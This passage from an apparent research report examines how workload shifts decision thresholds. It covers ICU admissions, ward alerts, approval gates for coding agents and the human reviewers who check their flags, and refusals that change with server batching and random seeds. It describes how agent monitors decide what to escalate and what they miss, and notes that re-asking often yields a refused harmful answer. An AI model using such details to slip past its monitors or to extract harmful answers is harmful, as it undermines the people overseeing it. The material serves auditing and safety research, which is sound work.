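The method depends on four assumptions. Occupancy must have a substantial effect on admissions, which it did in both California and England. It must be unrelated to how sick the arriving patients are. Kim and colleagues found no correlation between occupancy and their laboratory-based severity score, although this can't rule out unmeasured differences. A full unit must not lead doctors to admit anyone they would otherwise have refused. Finally, occupancy must affect patients only through the admission decision.

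The answer applies only to patients whose admission depended on the number of free beds. It doesn't cover people so sick that doctors would always find them a bed, or so well that they would never get one. The patients it does cover are the right group for an auditor, because they fall between the quiet-day and busy-day thresholds.

### When crowding does harm by other routes

The last of the four demands is the hardest to meet. Suppose that when the ICU is full, the wards are also overstretched, and that this alone raises every patient's risk of death by 1 percentage point. Then admissions account for only 0.6 of the 1.6-point difference in the English data, and the estimated benefit drops from 13 points to 5. If crowding accounts for all 1.6 points, the estimated benefit is zero. These errors are multiplied by about eight because the estimate divides the difference in deaths by the 12.4-point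 difference in admissions.

There are good reasons to suspect such harm. In *Mortality among Patients Admitted to Strained Intensive Care Units*, Gabler, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2013) studied 264,401 patients in 155 US ICUs. According to Pierson's summary in *Effects of ICU Capacity Strain on Patient Outcomes and ICU Discharge Timing*, patients admitted on strained days were more likely to die in hospital. A stricter admission threshold could also explain some of this pattern, because the patients admitted would be sicker. *The implications of intensive care unit capacity strain* cites studies in which crowded emergency departments gave antibiotics late or not at all. During the pandemic, ICUs gave each nurse more patients and brought in staff without ICU training, according to *The impact of intensive care strain on patients' outcomes* (2025), so occupancy figures from that time may also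 reflect worse care.

Harris and colleagues reply that crowding inside the ICU can't affect the two thirds of patients who never entered it. But when the ICU is full, the wards may be full too. *The implications of intensive care unit capacity strain* lists a lack of ward beds for recovering patients among the causes of ICU strain, and crowded wards could harm patients who are never admitted to the ICU.

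Kim and colleagues addressed this by adjusting for the average occupancy of every unit in which a patient stayed. That occupancy was only weakly correlated with ICU crowding at arrival (0.24), so they could separate the effects of the two. They also found that longer waits in the emergency department did not explain their results. However, the admission decision helps determine which units a patient stays in, so adjusting for crowding in those units could introduce a new bias.

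Keele and colleagues instead checked two groups of patients whose treatment hardly depended on free beds. In one group 96% went to the ICU, and in the other 9% did. If crowding harmed patients in ways other than keeping them out of the ICU, these patients should have died more often when beds were scarce. They did not, but the test was not very sensitive. For the group that nearly always went to the ICU, the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way on seven-day mortality. In their data, scarce beds lowered admissions by only 8.6 points, so if crowding directly raised mortality by 1 point, the estimated effect of admission would shift by about 12 points.

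### Harm, or less low-value care?

In California, patients who got into the ICU because it had a free bed had hospital stays that were 33% shorter on average. They were also 77% less likely to need a later transfer up to the ICU and 32% less likely to return to hospital within two weeks, though the result for returns was significant only at the 10% level. There was no clear effect on deaths. Doctors told Kim and colleagues that they would find a bed for anyone whose life was likely to depend on it, which would keep those patients out of the estimate.

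Harris and colleagues did find that prompt admission lowered 90-day mortality by 16.2 percentage points among patients whom a specialist had recommended for critical care, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 31.3. The unadjusted figures make this hard to interpret. In this group, 35.0% died when two or more beds were free, 41.8% when one was free and 35.9% when none was. If the shortage were causing the deaths, we would expect the highest death rate when no beds were free.

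The main evidence on the other side concerns discharge. *Outcomes among patients discharged from busy intensive care units* covers 200,730 patients discharged from 155 US ICUs between 2001 and 2008. Patients left 6.3 hours earlier on very strained days than on very quiet ones, and their odds of returning to the ICU were 1% higher. They were no more likely to die in hospital, and they did not stay in hospital longer overall. Penn Today's *When ICUs Get Busy, Doctors Triage Patients More Efficiently, Penn Study Finds* presents this as a reduction in "low-value extensions of ICU stays".

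Even if these findings show that a hospital can safely discharge ICU patients earlier, they don't rule out harm from refused admissions. The last six hours of a stay may matter little to a recovering patient, while the first six may matter a great deal to someone who is getting worse.

Mery and Kahn do make the low-value argument about admissions. Deaths in Calgary did not rise when beds were scarce, so they suggest that the ICU was only delaying death for some patients. But the study was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit from admission. Admission rates differed by about 10 percentage points, so if admission would have saved one in ten of the patients turned away, the overall death rate would have risen by only 1 point. The margin of error would have been about 3 points even if the 3,494 patients had been split into two equal groups.

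The effect of ICU admission may depend on the illness. *Association of ICU admission and outcomes in sepsis and acute respiratory failure* (2022) used hospital strain as an instrument for ICU admission at 27 US hospitals. The patients were very sick but did not need a ventilator or drugs to support their blood pressure in the emergency department. ICU admission raised the odds of death in hospital by 48% for patients with sepsis and lowered them by 25% for those with respiratory failure. A stricter standard on busy days would then have helped some patients and harmed others, and an average across both groups could hide both effects.

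The sepsis result also bears on a finding from the three Pennsylvania hospitals. Among sepsis patients who went to a ward, the odds of death were 61% higher when ICU occupancy was higher. This might mean that these patients needed the ICU, but the odds could also rise if ICU care made no difference to survival. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have a 30% risk of death and the other 80 have a 5% risk, wherever they are treated. If the ICU takes all 20 high-risk patients, 5% of ward patients die. If it has room for only ten, the ward death rate rises to 7.8%, although the total number of deaths stays the same. The researchers warned that unmeasured differences in severity might explain their result. An auditor should therefore count outcomes for everyone who arrived, not just those the gatekeeper refused.

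Instruments other than occupancy avoid the problem of crowding, but they haven't settled whether ICU admission helps patients. *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients*, which covers 8,201 patients, found the deciding doctor's specialty to be the best instrument and found no significant effect of ICU admission on hospital deaths. *Admission to intensive care* (2026), a review of decisions about very old patients, nevertheless concludes that people refused for lack of beds will probably suffer more illness and death. Other reviews of ICU strain may not help much, because they often address a different question. According to *Studies Excluded at Full-Text Review with Reasons for Exclusion*, one recent systematic review left out the English study because it used strain as an instrument.

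The standard used on quiet days is not necessarily correct. Robert and colleagues found that the French ICUs with more free beds admitted larger shares of both the least sick and the sickest patients, and some of these patients may have had little to gain. The extra comfort care in Calgary could mean that doctors gave up too early on busy days, or that on quiet days they gave aggressive treatment to dying people who did not want it. Comparing each decision with the patient's recorded wishes would help distinguish these explanations. Mery and Kahn recommend discussing those wishes when a patient enters hospital, before an emergency makes the number of free beds part of the decision.

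### Early-warning alerts

Hospitals also use software to pick out patients who may need the ICU. An early-warning score adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and staff call for help when the total reaches a threshold. More complex models estimate risk from a patient's records. *An Examination of Early Transfers to the ICU*, by Hu, Chan and colleagues, considers one such model, EDIP2, as a basis for moving patients to the ICU early.

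A hospital could set the threshold so that the number of alerts matches what its response team can handle, as in the capacity-matching rule from the example of the 50 daily reviews. There is little direct evidence on clinical thresholds set this way, so it is hard to say how common the practice is or how it affects patients.

Load can also affect alerts when the threshold is fixed, because the score depends on measurements that busy nurses may not have time to take. *Patients and staff perspectives on hospital ward strain* (2026) cites evidence that missed vital-sign checks are common on overstretched wards. Suppose a patient should score 3 points for rapid breathing, 2 for low oxygen and 2 for a fast pulse, and the alert threshold is 7. If nobody counts the patient's breaths and the software treats the missing value as normal, the score is 4 and no alert goes out. This behavior is realistic,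 since Harris and colleagues followed the recommended practice of giving missing values zero points in their own severity scores.

The same review links higher nurse staffing to fewer failures to respond to patients with the most abnormal vital signs. On a short-staffed ward, then, a sick patient may be less likely to trigger an alert and less likely to get help if one goes out. An auditor can look for both problems by comparing the share of missing measurements and response times across shifts with different staffing. This requires the software to record a missed measurement as missing, even if the score counts it as zero.

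## Testing AI monitors and the people who review their flags

AI agents that write software also run commands, and a wrong command can delete a database or publish a password. Many operators use an approval gate, where a monitor scores each action for risk, lets low-scoring actions run, and holds the rest for a person to review. The reviewers' workload can change which actions the monitor flags, how carefully people respond to the flags, or both, as it can with a hospital's early-warning alerts.

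Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a gate in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Actions that only read or search files run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder and actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the gate hands over to the user, or stops the agent if no user is present. Whether a person gets involved therefore depends on the number of earlier blocks as well as the action's risk.

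Codex, an agent from OpenAI, works in a restricted workspace called a sandbox. OpenAI reports that when a second agent reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox, it approves around 99% of them, and sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

Users can also move the threshold. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules cover every command that starts with "python", which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Such broad rules apply under manual approval but not when the classifier is on. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. An auditor who read only the vendor's default settings would get the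 operating threshold wrong for these users.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan tested a guard on 125 proposed actions, deliberately weighted toward hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The error weights given earlier come from this table of costs:

| Correct label | Cost if the action runs automatically | Cost if the guard escalates it |
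|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

These penalties favour caution. If an action is either safe or one the guard should block, escalating it carries a penalty of 1, while letting it run carries an expected penalty of 50 times the chance that it should be blocked. Escalating therefore has the lower expected penalty once that chance exceeds 2%. Over the whole set, escalating everything gives a total penalty of 42 + 31 = 73, and letting everything run gives 52 × 5 + 31 × 50 = 1,810. When a small language model scored the unclear cases, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything.

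The cost table assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Turan then replaces that assumption with a formula for the reviewer's reliability:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, load is the number of actions they have reviewed so far, and C is their capacity. If C is 25, r is 1 for the first 25 reviews and then falls by 0.02 with each further review. It is 0.6 at the 45th review, reaches 0.2 at the 65th and stays there.

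A dangerous action can now get through because the guard lets it run or because a tired reviewer approves it. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions the guard should escalate:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
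| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse because safe actions use up some of the reviewer's reliable early reviews. Capacity matters even more than the threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees everything lets through less danger (39%) than one with a capacity of 25 at the best threshold (42%).

The harm from escalating too much depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could start with the highest scores, escalating more would never let more danger through under this formula. Each extra action would go to the end of the queue, where it could not affect earlier reviews, and the reviewer would still have at least a 20% chance of stopping it if it was dangerous. A team reviewing yesterday's bank alerts can work in this order, but someone answering a coding agent's requests one by one cannot. Order also affects the figures in the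 table. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, the formula would give about 52% instead of 57% for full escalation with a capacity of 25.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the benefit of escalating less has been shown only in the model. The set of actions is small, and the labels are one person's judgements. The modelled reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers after a break.

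Turan also measured how much reviewers disagree about risk, but used three language-model personas in place of people. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. If human reviewers differ this much, a change of shift could look like load drift. People do seem to vary widely in how much freedom they give agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they granted, while differences between types of work explained 2.1%. An auditor should therefore compare each reviewer's decisions in busy periods with the same person's decisions in quiet ones.

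### How often people catch a dangerous command

The most direct evidence on human reviewers comes from a trial Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

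The testers' catch rate declined, as Turan assumed it would. But Turan's reviewer starts by catching everything, while these testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If their early rate had held throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Long sessions therefore account for only a small part of the misses, and an auditor who saw only the overall catch rate of 13.6% would be mostly wrong to blame overload.

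There are reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was comparing people with its own product. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts before reaching it may have been the least careful from the start.

Even if the decline is real, it could come from fatigue or from reviewers learning that almost every prompt is safe. Tired reviewers should improve after a break, but those who have learned to expect safe prompts may keep approving without reading even when rested. An auditor could help separate the two causes by placing some test commands late in a session and others just after a break.

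Data from real use also favour the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose which mode to use, and a language model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the trial.

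A human check after the classifier would have added little in the trial, since the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. This is a problem for the rule that hands a session to the user after repeated blocks, because it sends the most troubled sessions to a human, and the humans in the trial did worse than the classifier. People may look harder at a rare request that follows several blocks than at the fiftieth routine one, but the trial did not test this.

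Human reviewers can also get worse by raising more false alarms, an error that Turan's reviewer never makes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms in a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Time of day is only a rough stand-in for workload, but the result is a good reason to test reviewers with safe items as well as dangerous ones.

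### What approval rates can show

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because most permission prompts concern safe commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading. But suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and that the user rejects 20 others for ordinary reasons. Missing all 10 dangerous prompts instead of catching them would raise the user's approval rate only from 97% to 98%.

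*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents working faster than people can review their work, and warns that this can begin long before any visible failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output, a form of seeded case, and tracking whether users disagree with the agent less over time. The planted errors are the better test, because disagreement should also fall if the agent improves.

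Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that users engage more when they have a real choice to make. It does not measure inattention, because a plan is easier to judge than a shell command and users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach.

Experienced users may also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous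 commands, because the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much (17%).

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

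Load may explain some of this, since 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. But the survey relied on self-reports and did not compare busy and quiet periods. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions, so most of these developers could not easily check whether their habits had changed.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 22.4% of survey respondents refused to give an agent blanket permission and wanted it to ask each time. But people may not read each request. One participant described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely.

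### Reviews of agent-written code

Code review leaves better records than permission prompts. A developer or an agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, request changes or only comment. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. They split each person's reviews into an early and a late half:

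| | Early reviews | Late reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The proposed changes did not get smaller over the period, so their size does not explain the rise in approvals.

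The longer times include the time a pull request spent waiting, so they don't necessarily show more careful reading. We would expect longer waits, fewer comments and more approvals from reviewers with a growing backlog. Yu and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that reviewers approve by habit as their workload grows.

Two other results from the study make load a less convincing cause. A backlog should affect all of a reviewer's work, but in the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests from people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents rose from 30.7% to 41.7% over roughly the same period. Reviews that took longer were also not significantly more likely to end in approval. Reviewers may have come to trust agents more, perhaps with good reason. The companies updated their agents that year, and the study didn't measure code quality directly,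 so better code could explain the rise.

Review times can also mislead. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at coding agents' changes that were meant to make software run faster. Accepted changes closed in a median of 1.2 hours and rejected ones in 24.3 hours. A quick acceptance could mean a careless review or an obviously good change. Some rejections involved no human decision, because an inactivity rule for one agent, Devin, had closed the request. An auditor should count these closures separately, or a team that was too busy to respond would appear to have become stricter.

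### Software that allows for limited reviewers

If reviewers have limited time and make more mistakes as they tire, the monitor could take this into account when it decides what to escalate. Researchers call this approach learning to defer. In its basic form, the software sends a case to a person if the person is at least as likely as the software to get it right. Mou and colleagues give a version for a reviewer whose accuracy changes. The software sends case x to the reviewer at time t if

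Pₜ(reviewer is right | x) ≥ P(software is right | x)

Only the reviewer's chance of being right changes during a shift. Suppose the software has an 85% chance of being right about a case, and the reviewer has a 90% chance when fresh and 80% when tired. The case goes to the reviewer early in the shift and to the software later on. This is a sensible way to reduce errors, but it means identical cases may be treated differently depending on load. That counts as load drift unless the stated standard provides for it, so an operator should write the rule down and log the reviewer's estimated reliability with each decision.

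A simpler approach is to limit how many cases each person gets. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system called DeCCaF to assign fraud alerts. It estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each alert correctly, then looks for the assignment with the highest total, given how many alerts each analyst can take in a batch. Suppose two analysts can take one alert each, with these chances of being right:

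| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 95% | 90% |
| Second analyst | 90% | 60% |

The first analyst is more likely than the second to judge either alert correctly. If the first analyst takes alert A, the second has a 60% chance of judging alert B correctly, and together they can expect 1.55 correct decisions. If the first takes alert B and the second takes alert A, they can expect 1.8. But on a day when only alert A arrives, the first analyst should take it. Who reviews an alert therefore depends on what else arrived, even though nobody has changed the threshold.

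In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the average cost of errors by 8.4% compared with other methods. DeCCaF deals with limited time but not with fatigue, because the analysts' error rates depended on the alert and not on how many alerts they had already handled.

Alves and colleagues also point out a weakness in some other deferral systems. Developers may train the software together with the rule for escalating cases, so that the software specialises in the cases it will keep. If staff are absent, it has to decide the cases it handles worst. An auditor should therefore check how the software performs on cases that would normally go to a person.

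FALCON, the system proposed in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), assumes that reviewers improve briefly as they settle into the work, then tire and decline along an S-shaped curve. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls toward 50%. For a session of 100 cases, the formula gives an accuracy of about 91% after 25 reviews, 73% after 50 and 54% after 75. Accuracy falls more steeply in Turan's model, where a reviewer with a capacity of 25 drops to 50% at the 50th review and 20% at the 75th.

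Each case FALCON gives a reviewer adds to their workload and affects their accuracy on later cases, so the software learns to weigh the benefit of a review against that effect, much as an admission rule weighs admitting a patient against keeping a bed free. FALCON beat methods that assume a reviewer's accuracy stays constant on four sets of images. But the reviewers were simulated, their fatigue followed the type of curve FALCON had trained on, and they did not recover until the next session. The result shows that knowing a reviewer's fatigue curve is useful, but it doesn't establish that the curve is known for any real reviewer.

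Mou and colleagues came closer to a real test by replaying 200 answers from each of three people who had labelled small photographs. Their method raised the combined accuracy of person and software by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over a method that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. Much of the benefit came from learning when each person usually did worse. In simulations, removing feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points when the person followed the expected pattern. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from that pattern.

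Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the software can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it sends them. If it classifies the reviewer as tired and stops sending cases, it cannot detect when they recover. The researchers suggest sending an occasional case to check.

All of these methods also require a correct answer to compare against, even if it is only available afterwards. Photographs have agreed labels, and a bank often learns later whether a payment was fraudulent. For an agent's command, the correct decision may depend on what the user intended, and the disagreement among Turan's personas suggests that reviewers may not agree on that decision. An operator would probably have to estimate reliability from planted commands that almost everyone would call dangerous, and reviewers may do worse on subtler ones.

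### AI graders under quotas, backlogs and deadlines

An AI monitor doesn't get tired, and the classifier in Anthropic's trial performed as well in long sessions as in short ones. But a monitor built on a language model follows written instructions, and an operator under pressure could change those instructions or tell the monitor about the pressure. None of these studies gave an AI monitor a quota, a backlog or a deadline, so they provide no direct evidence on whether such pressure would change its pass rate.

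The closest evidence comes from the two stages of Claude Code's classifier. The first stage has an instruction to "err on the side of blocking" and gives an immediate yes or no. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same material with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully. Anthropic compared the first stage alone with both stages together:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
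|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces mistaken blocks from 850 to 40. An operator who sent every block to a person would have a strong reason to want that reduction. The second stage also lets through more dangerous actions, but the 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases and could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

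This comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction, because the second stage also has more room to reason and sees only what the first stage flagged. It can clear those flags but cannot add new ones, so the two stages together cannot miss less than the first stage alone. The figures do show that an operator can move a monitor's operating threshold a long way without changing a numerical cutoff, so an auditor needs the history of the monitor's instructions as well as its settings.

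A fairly simple way to test whether pressure changes a monitor's standards would be to give it the same actions several times, changing only one sentence in its instructions. One version would set a quota, such as approving about 95% of actions. Another would give a backlog of 400 requests, and a third would set a one-minute deadline. The tester would also repeat the original instructions, because a language model may not give the same answer every time. The actions would have known labels, so the tester could see whether any extra approvals were mistakes.

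The three versions would need different interpretations. A quota is an order to change the pass rate, so a monitor that follows it is doing what the operator asked, and the auditor would then check whether the operator's published policy allows it. Queue length doesn't affect whether a command is dangerous, so if mentioning it makes the monitor approve more commands, that is load drift. A deadline might change how the monitor weighs the evidence, or it might simply cut short its reasoning. Rerunning the deadline version with a fixed amount of reasoning would help to separate the two.

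## Testing refusals under server load

Server load can change a language model's answer even when the instructions, prompt and model weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. If the model acts as a gatekeeper by refusing harmful requests, the change can turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse. The best-documented cause is how servers group requests, and its effect on refusals seems to be small. An operator who switches to a cheaper model or skips a safety check at busy times could shift the standard for refusals much more.

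### Why batching changes the arithmetic

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware, and batches tend to be larger when the server is busier. To produce each word, the model adds up long lists of numbers, and the software chooses the order of addition partly by batch size. The order can change the total because computers round after each step.

*Notes & Learnings* (2025) gives an example in half precision, a 16-bit number format that has room only for whole numbers in the range from 1,024 to 2,048:

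- (1230 + 23.4) + 23.4 gives 1276, because the first sum rounds to 1253 and the second to 1276.
- 1230 + (23.4 + 23.4) gives 1277, because the small numbers first add up to 46.8 and the total of 1276.8 then rounds up.

According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of research by the AI company Thinking Machines, answers vary mainly because load varies, and the batch size with it. The summary adds that parallel processors do finish their work in an unpredictable order, but that this popular explanation is not the main reason answers vary.

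A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and, at a setting called temperature zero, always picks the one with the highest score. A rounding difference can therefore change the choice only if the top two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text both alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). All 62 changes occurred where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of steps. When they ran the text alone twice, nothing changed.

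One changed token can alter the rest of the reply, because the model chooses each token in light of the ones before it. Suppose that a reply to a borderline request could begin with "I", as in "I can't help with that", or with "Sure". If "I" scores 20.03 and "Sure" scores 20.00, a shift of 0.05 in the gap can turn a refusal into an answer. Refusals are especially exposed to this, because they depend mainly on the first few tokens of the reply, according to research that Kaya (2026) cites in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

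The effect does not grow steadily with load. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical error statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64. With 384-token texts, batches of 8 and 16 changed the scores but a batch of 32 did not, and with 512-token texts no batch size changed them. In a single-prompt demonstration from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a batch of 8 changed the reply from the 58th token onward, while batches of 32 and 128 gave the same reply as running the prompt alone. An auditor who tries only one batch size or prompt length could wrongly conclude that the server is unaffected.

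A small difference has more chances to affect a long answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two larger models 1,319 maths problems at three levels of load: 8 requests at a time, 64 at a time and all at once.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the wording changed with load | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
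| Accuracy across the three loads | 93.7–94.0% | 94.6–94.9% |

Load changed individual answers but made neither model noticeably better or worse. If refusals behave the same way, two people who send the same request may get different decisions even though the operating threshold has not moved.

### How often refusals change

Kadadekar tested refusals directly in four linked studies. The first used three small models at temperature zero and compared each prompt's result alone with its result in batches of up to 32. The safety prompts included harmful requests, questions that test for bias, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The other prompts tested capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning. Batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the capability labels. These rates should have been about the same if batching disturbed all answers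 equally. In a smaller repeat with prompts whose labels were more likely to change, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%.

Software had assigned these labels, so Kadadekar had a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes. Seventeen were real, and the other 46 were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a different decision. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. That is close to the uncorrected 0.14% for capability labels, so scoring errors may explain much of the original gap. The correction depends on one person's judgement.

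Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the gap disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Among the safety changes, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way, so there was no general tilt toward unsafe answers. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. A model's rate correlated strongly with how often batching changed its wording (0.91), but the type of safety training did not predict it. An auditor can therefore screen models with little effort by counting changed replies before anyone judges whether the replies are safe. The rates may be too high because software scored these answers too.

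In another study, Kadadekar tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch and found no overall effect, but the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 changes that had a clear direction, 28 were toward unsafe answers. This imbalance is a reason to repeat the test with a larger sample, particularly since Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

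In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause by taking 55 prompts whose labels had changed and running them on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. With the standard kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic), 22 labels changed again. With batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, none did. This is strong evidence that the order of arithmetic caused those 22 changes, at least for these small models on one type of chip. The other 33 labels did not change again with the standard kernels, so a change that an auditor finds on one server may not recur on another.

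Operators have a reason not to use batch-invariant kernels everywhere, because the kernels can slow a server down, which matters most when it is overloaded. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, took 1.7 to 10 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), the speed of a batch of eleven requests was 56% lower when one of them needed repeatable output than when all eleven were treated as ordinary.

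### Running a paired refusal test

An auditor with access to the server can apply the same method in five steps:

1. Collect harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and ordinary questions as a control.
2. Run each prompt alone, twice, on the model, hardware and software that customers use. Any difference between these two runs has some cause other than batching.
3. Run the prompts again at each batch size the server reaches, with other requests filling the batch.
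4. Give every pair whose label changed to a person who does not know which reply came from which load.
5. Count refusals that became answers separately from answers that became refusals, and compare both with the changes in the control questions.

If the true rate is 0.16%, the chance of seeing at least one flip among n prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.0016)ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 1,870 prompts. For the most fragile of Kadadekar's 15 models, with a rate of 2.39%, about 125 prompts would be enough. A test with 200 prompts and no flips therefore says little about a model with a typical rate.

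A single flip also can't show whether the standard became stricter or looser. Even if every flip goes the same way, it takes six to make chance an unlikely explanation, since six flips would all go the same way by luck about 3% of the time. At a flip rate of 0.16%, getting six would take about 3,750 prompts on average.

### Random seeds and temperature

Many services set the temperature above zero, so the model chooses at random among the likelier tokens. A number called the seed determines the random choices. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion weights, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model judged whether each reply refused, complied or partly complied. The table gives the share of prompts whose label was not the same every time:

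| | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

These shares are far above 0.16%, but they measure something different. Larsen gave each prompt up to 20 chances to change, counted a move between refusal and partial compliance as a change, and did not have the changes checked by hand. With only two labels, the average over all 20 runs falls from 24.9% to between 11.4% and 17.8%, depending on how partial answers count. The judge also caused some of the changes, since it gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 produced five identical replies at temperature zero.

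Random sampling seems to affect refusals much more than batching does. For prompts that had produced a harmful answer at least once, Larsen estimated that a user would typically need only two tries to get one. Someone who wants a harmful answer would therefore gain more from asking again than from waiting for a busy hour.

An auditor can learn almost nothing about the effect of load from one refusal at night and one answer at midday. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 80% of the time, whatever the load. If the auditor sends that request twice, the model will refuse once and answer once 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The auditor has to send each prompt many times in both periods and compare the refusal rates.

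### Cheaper models and skipped checks

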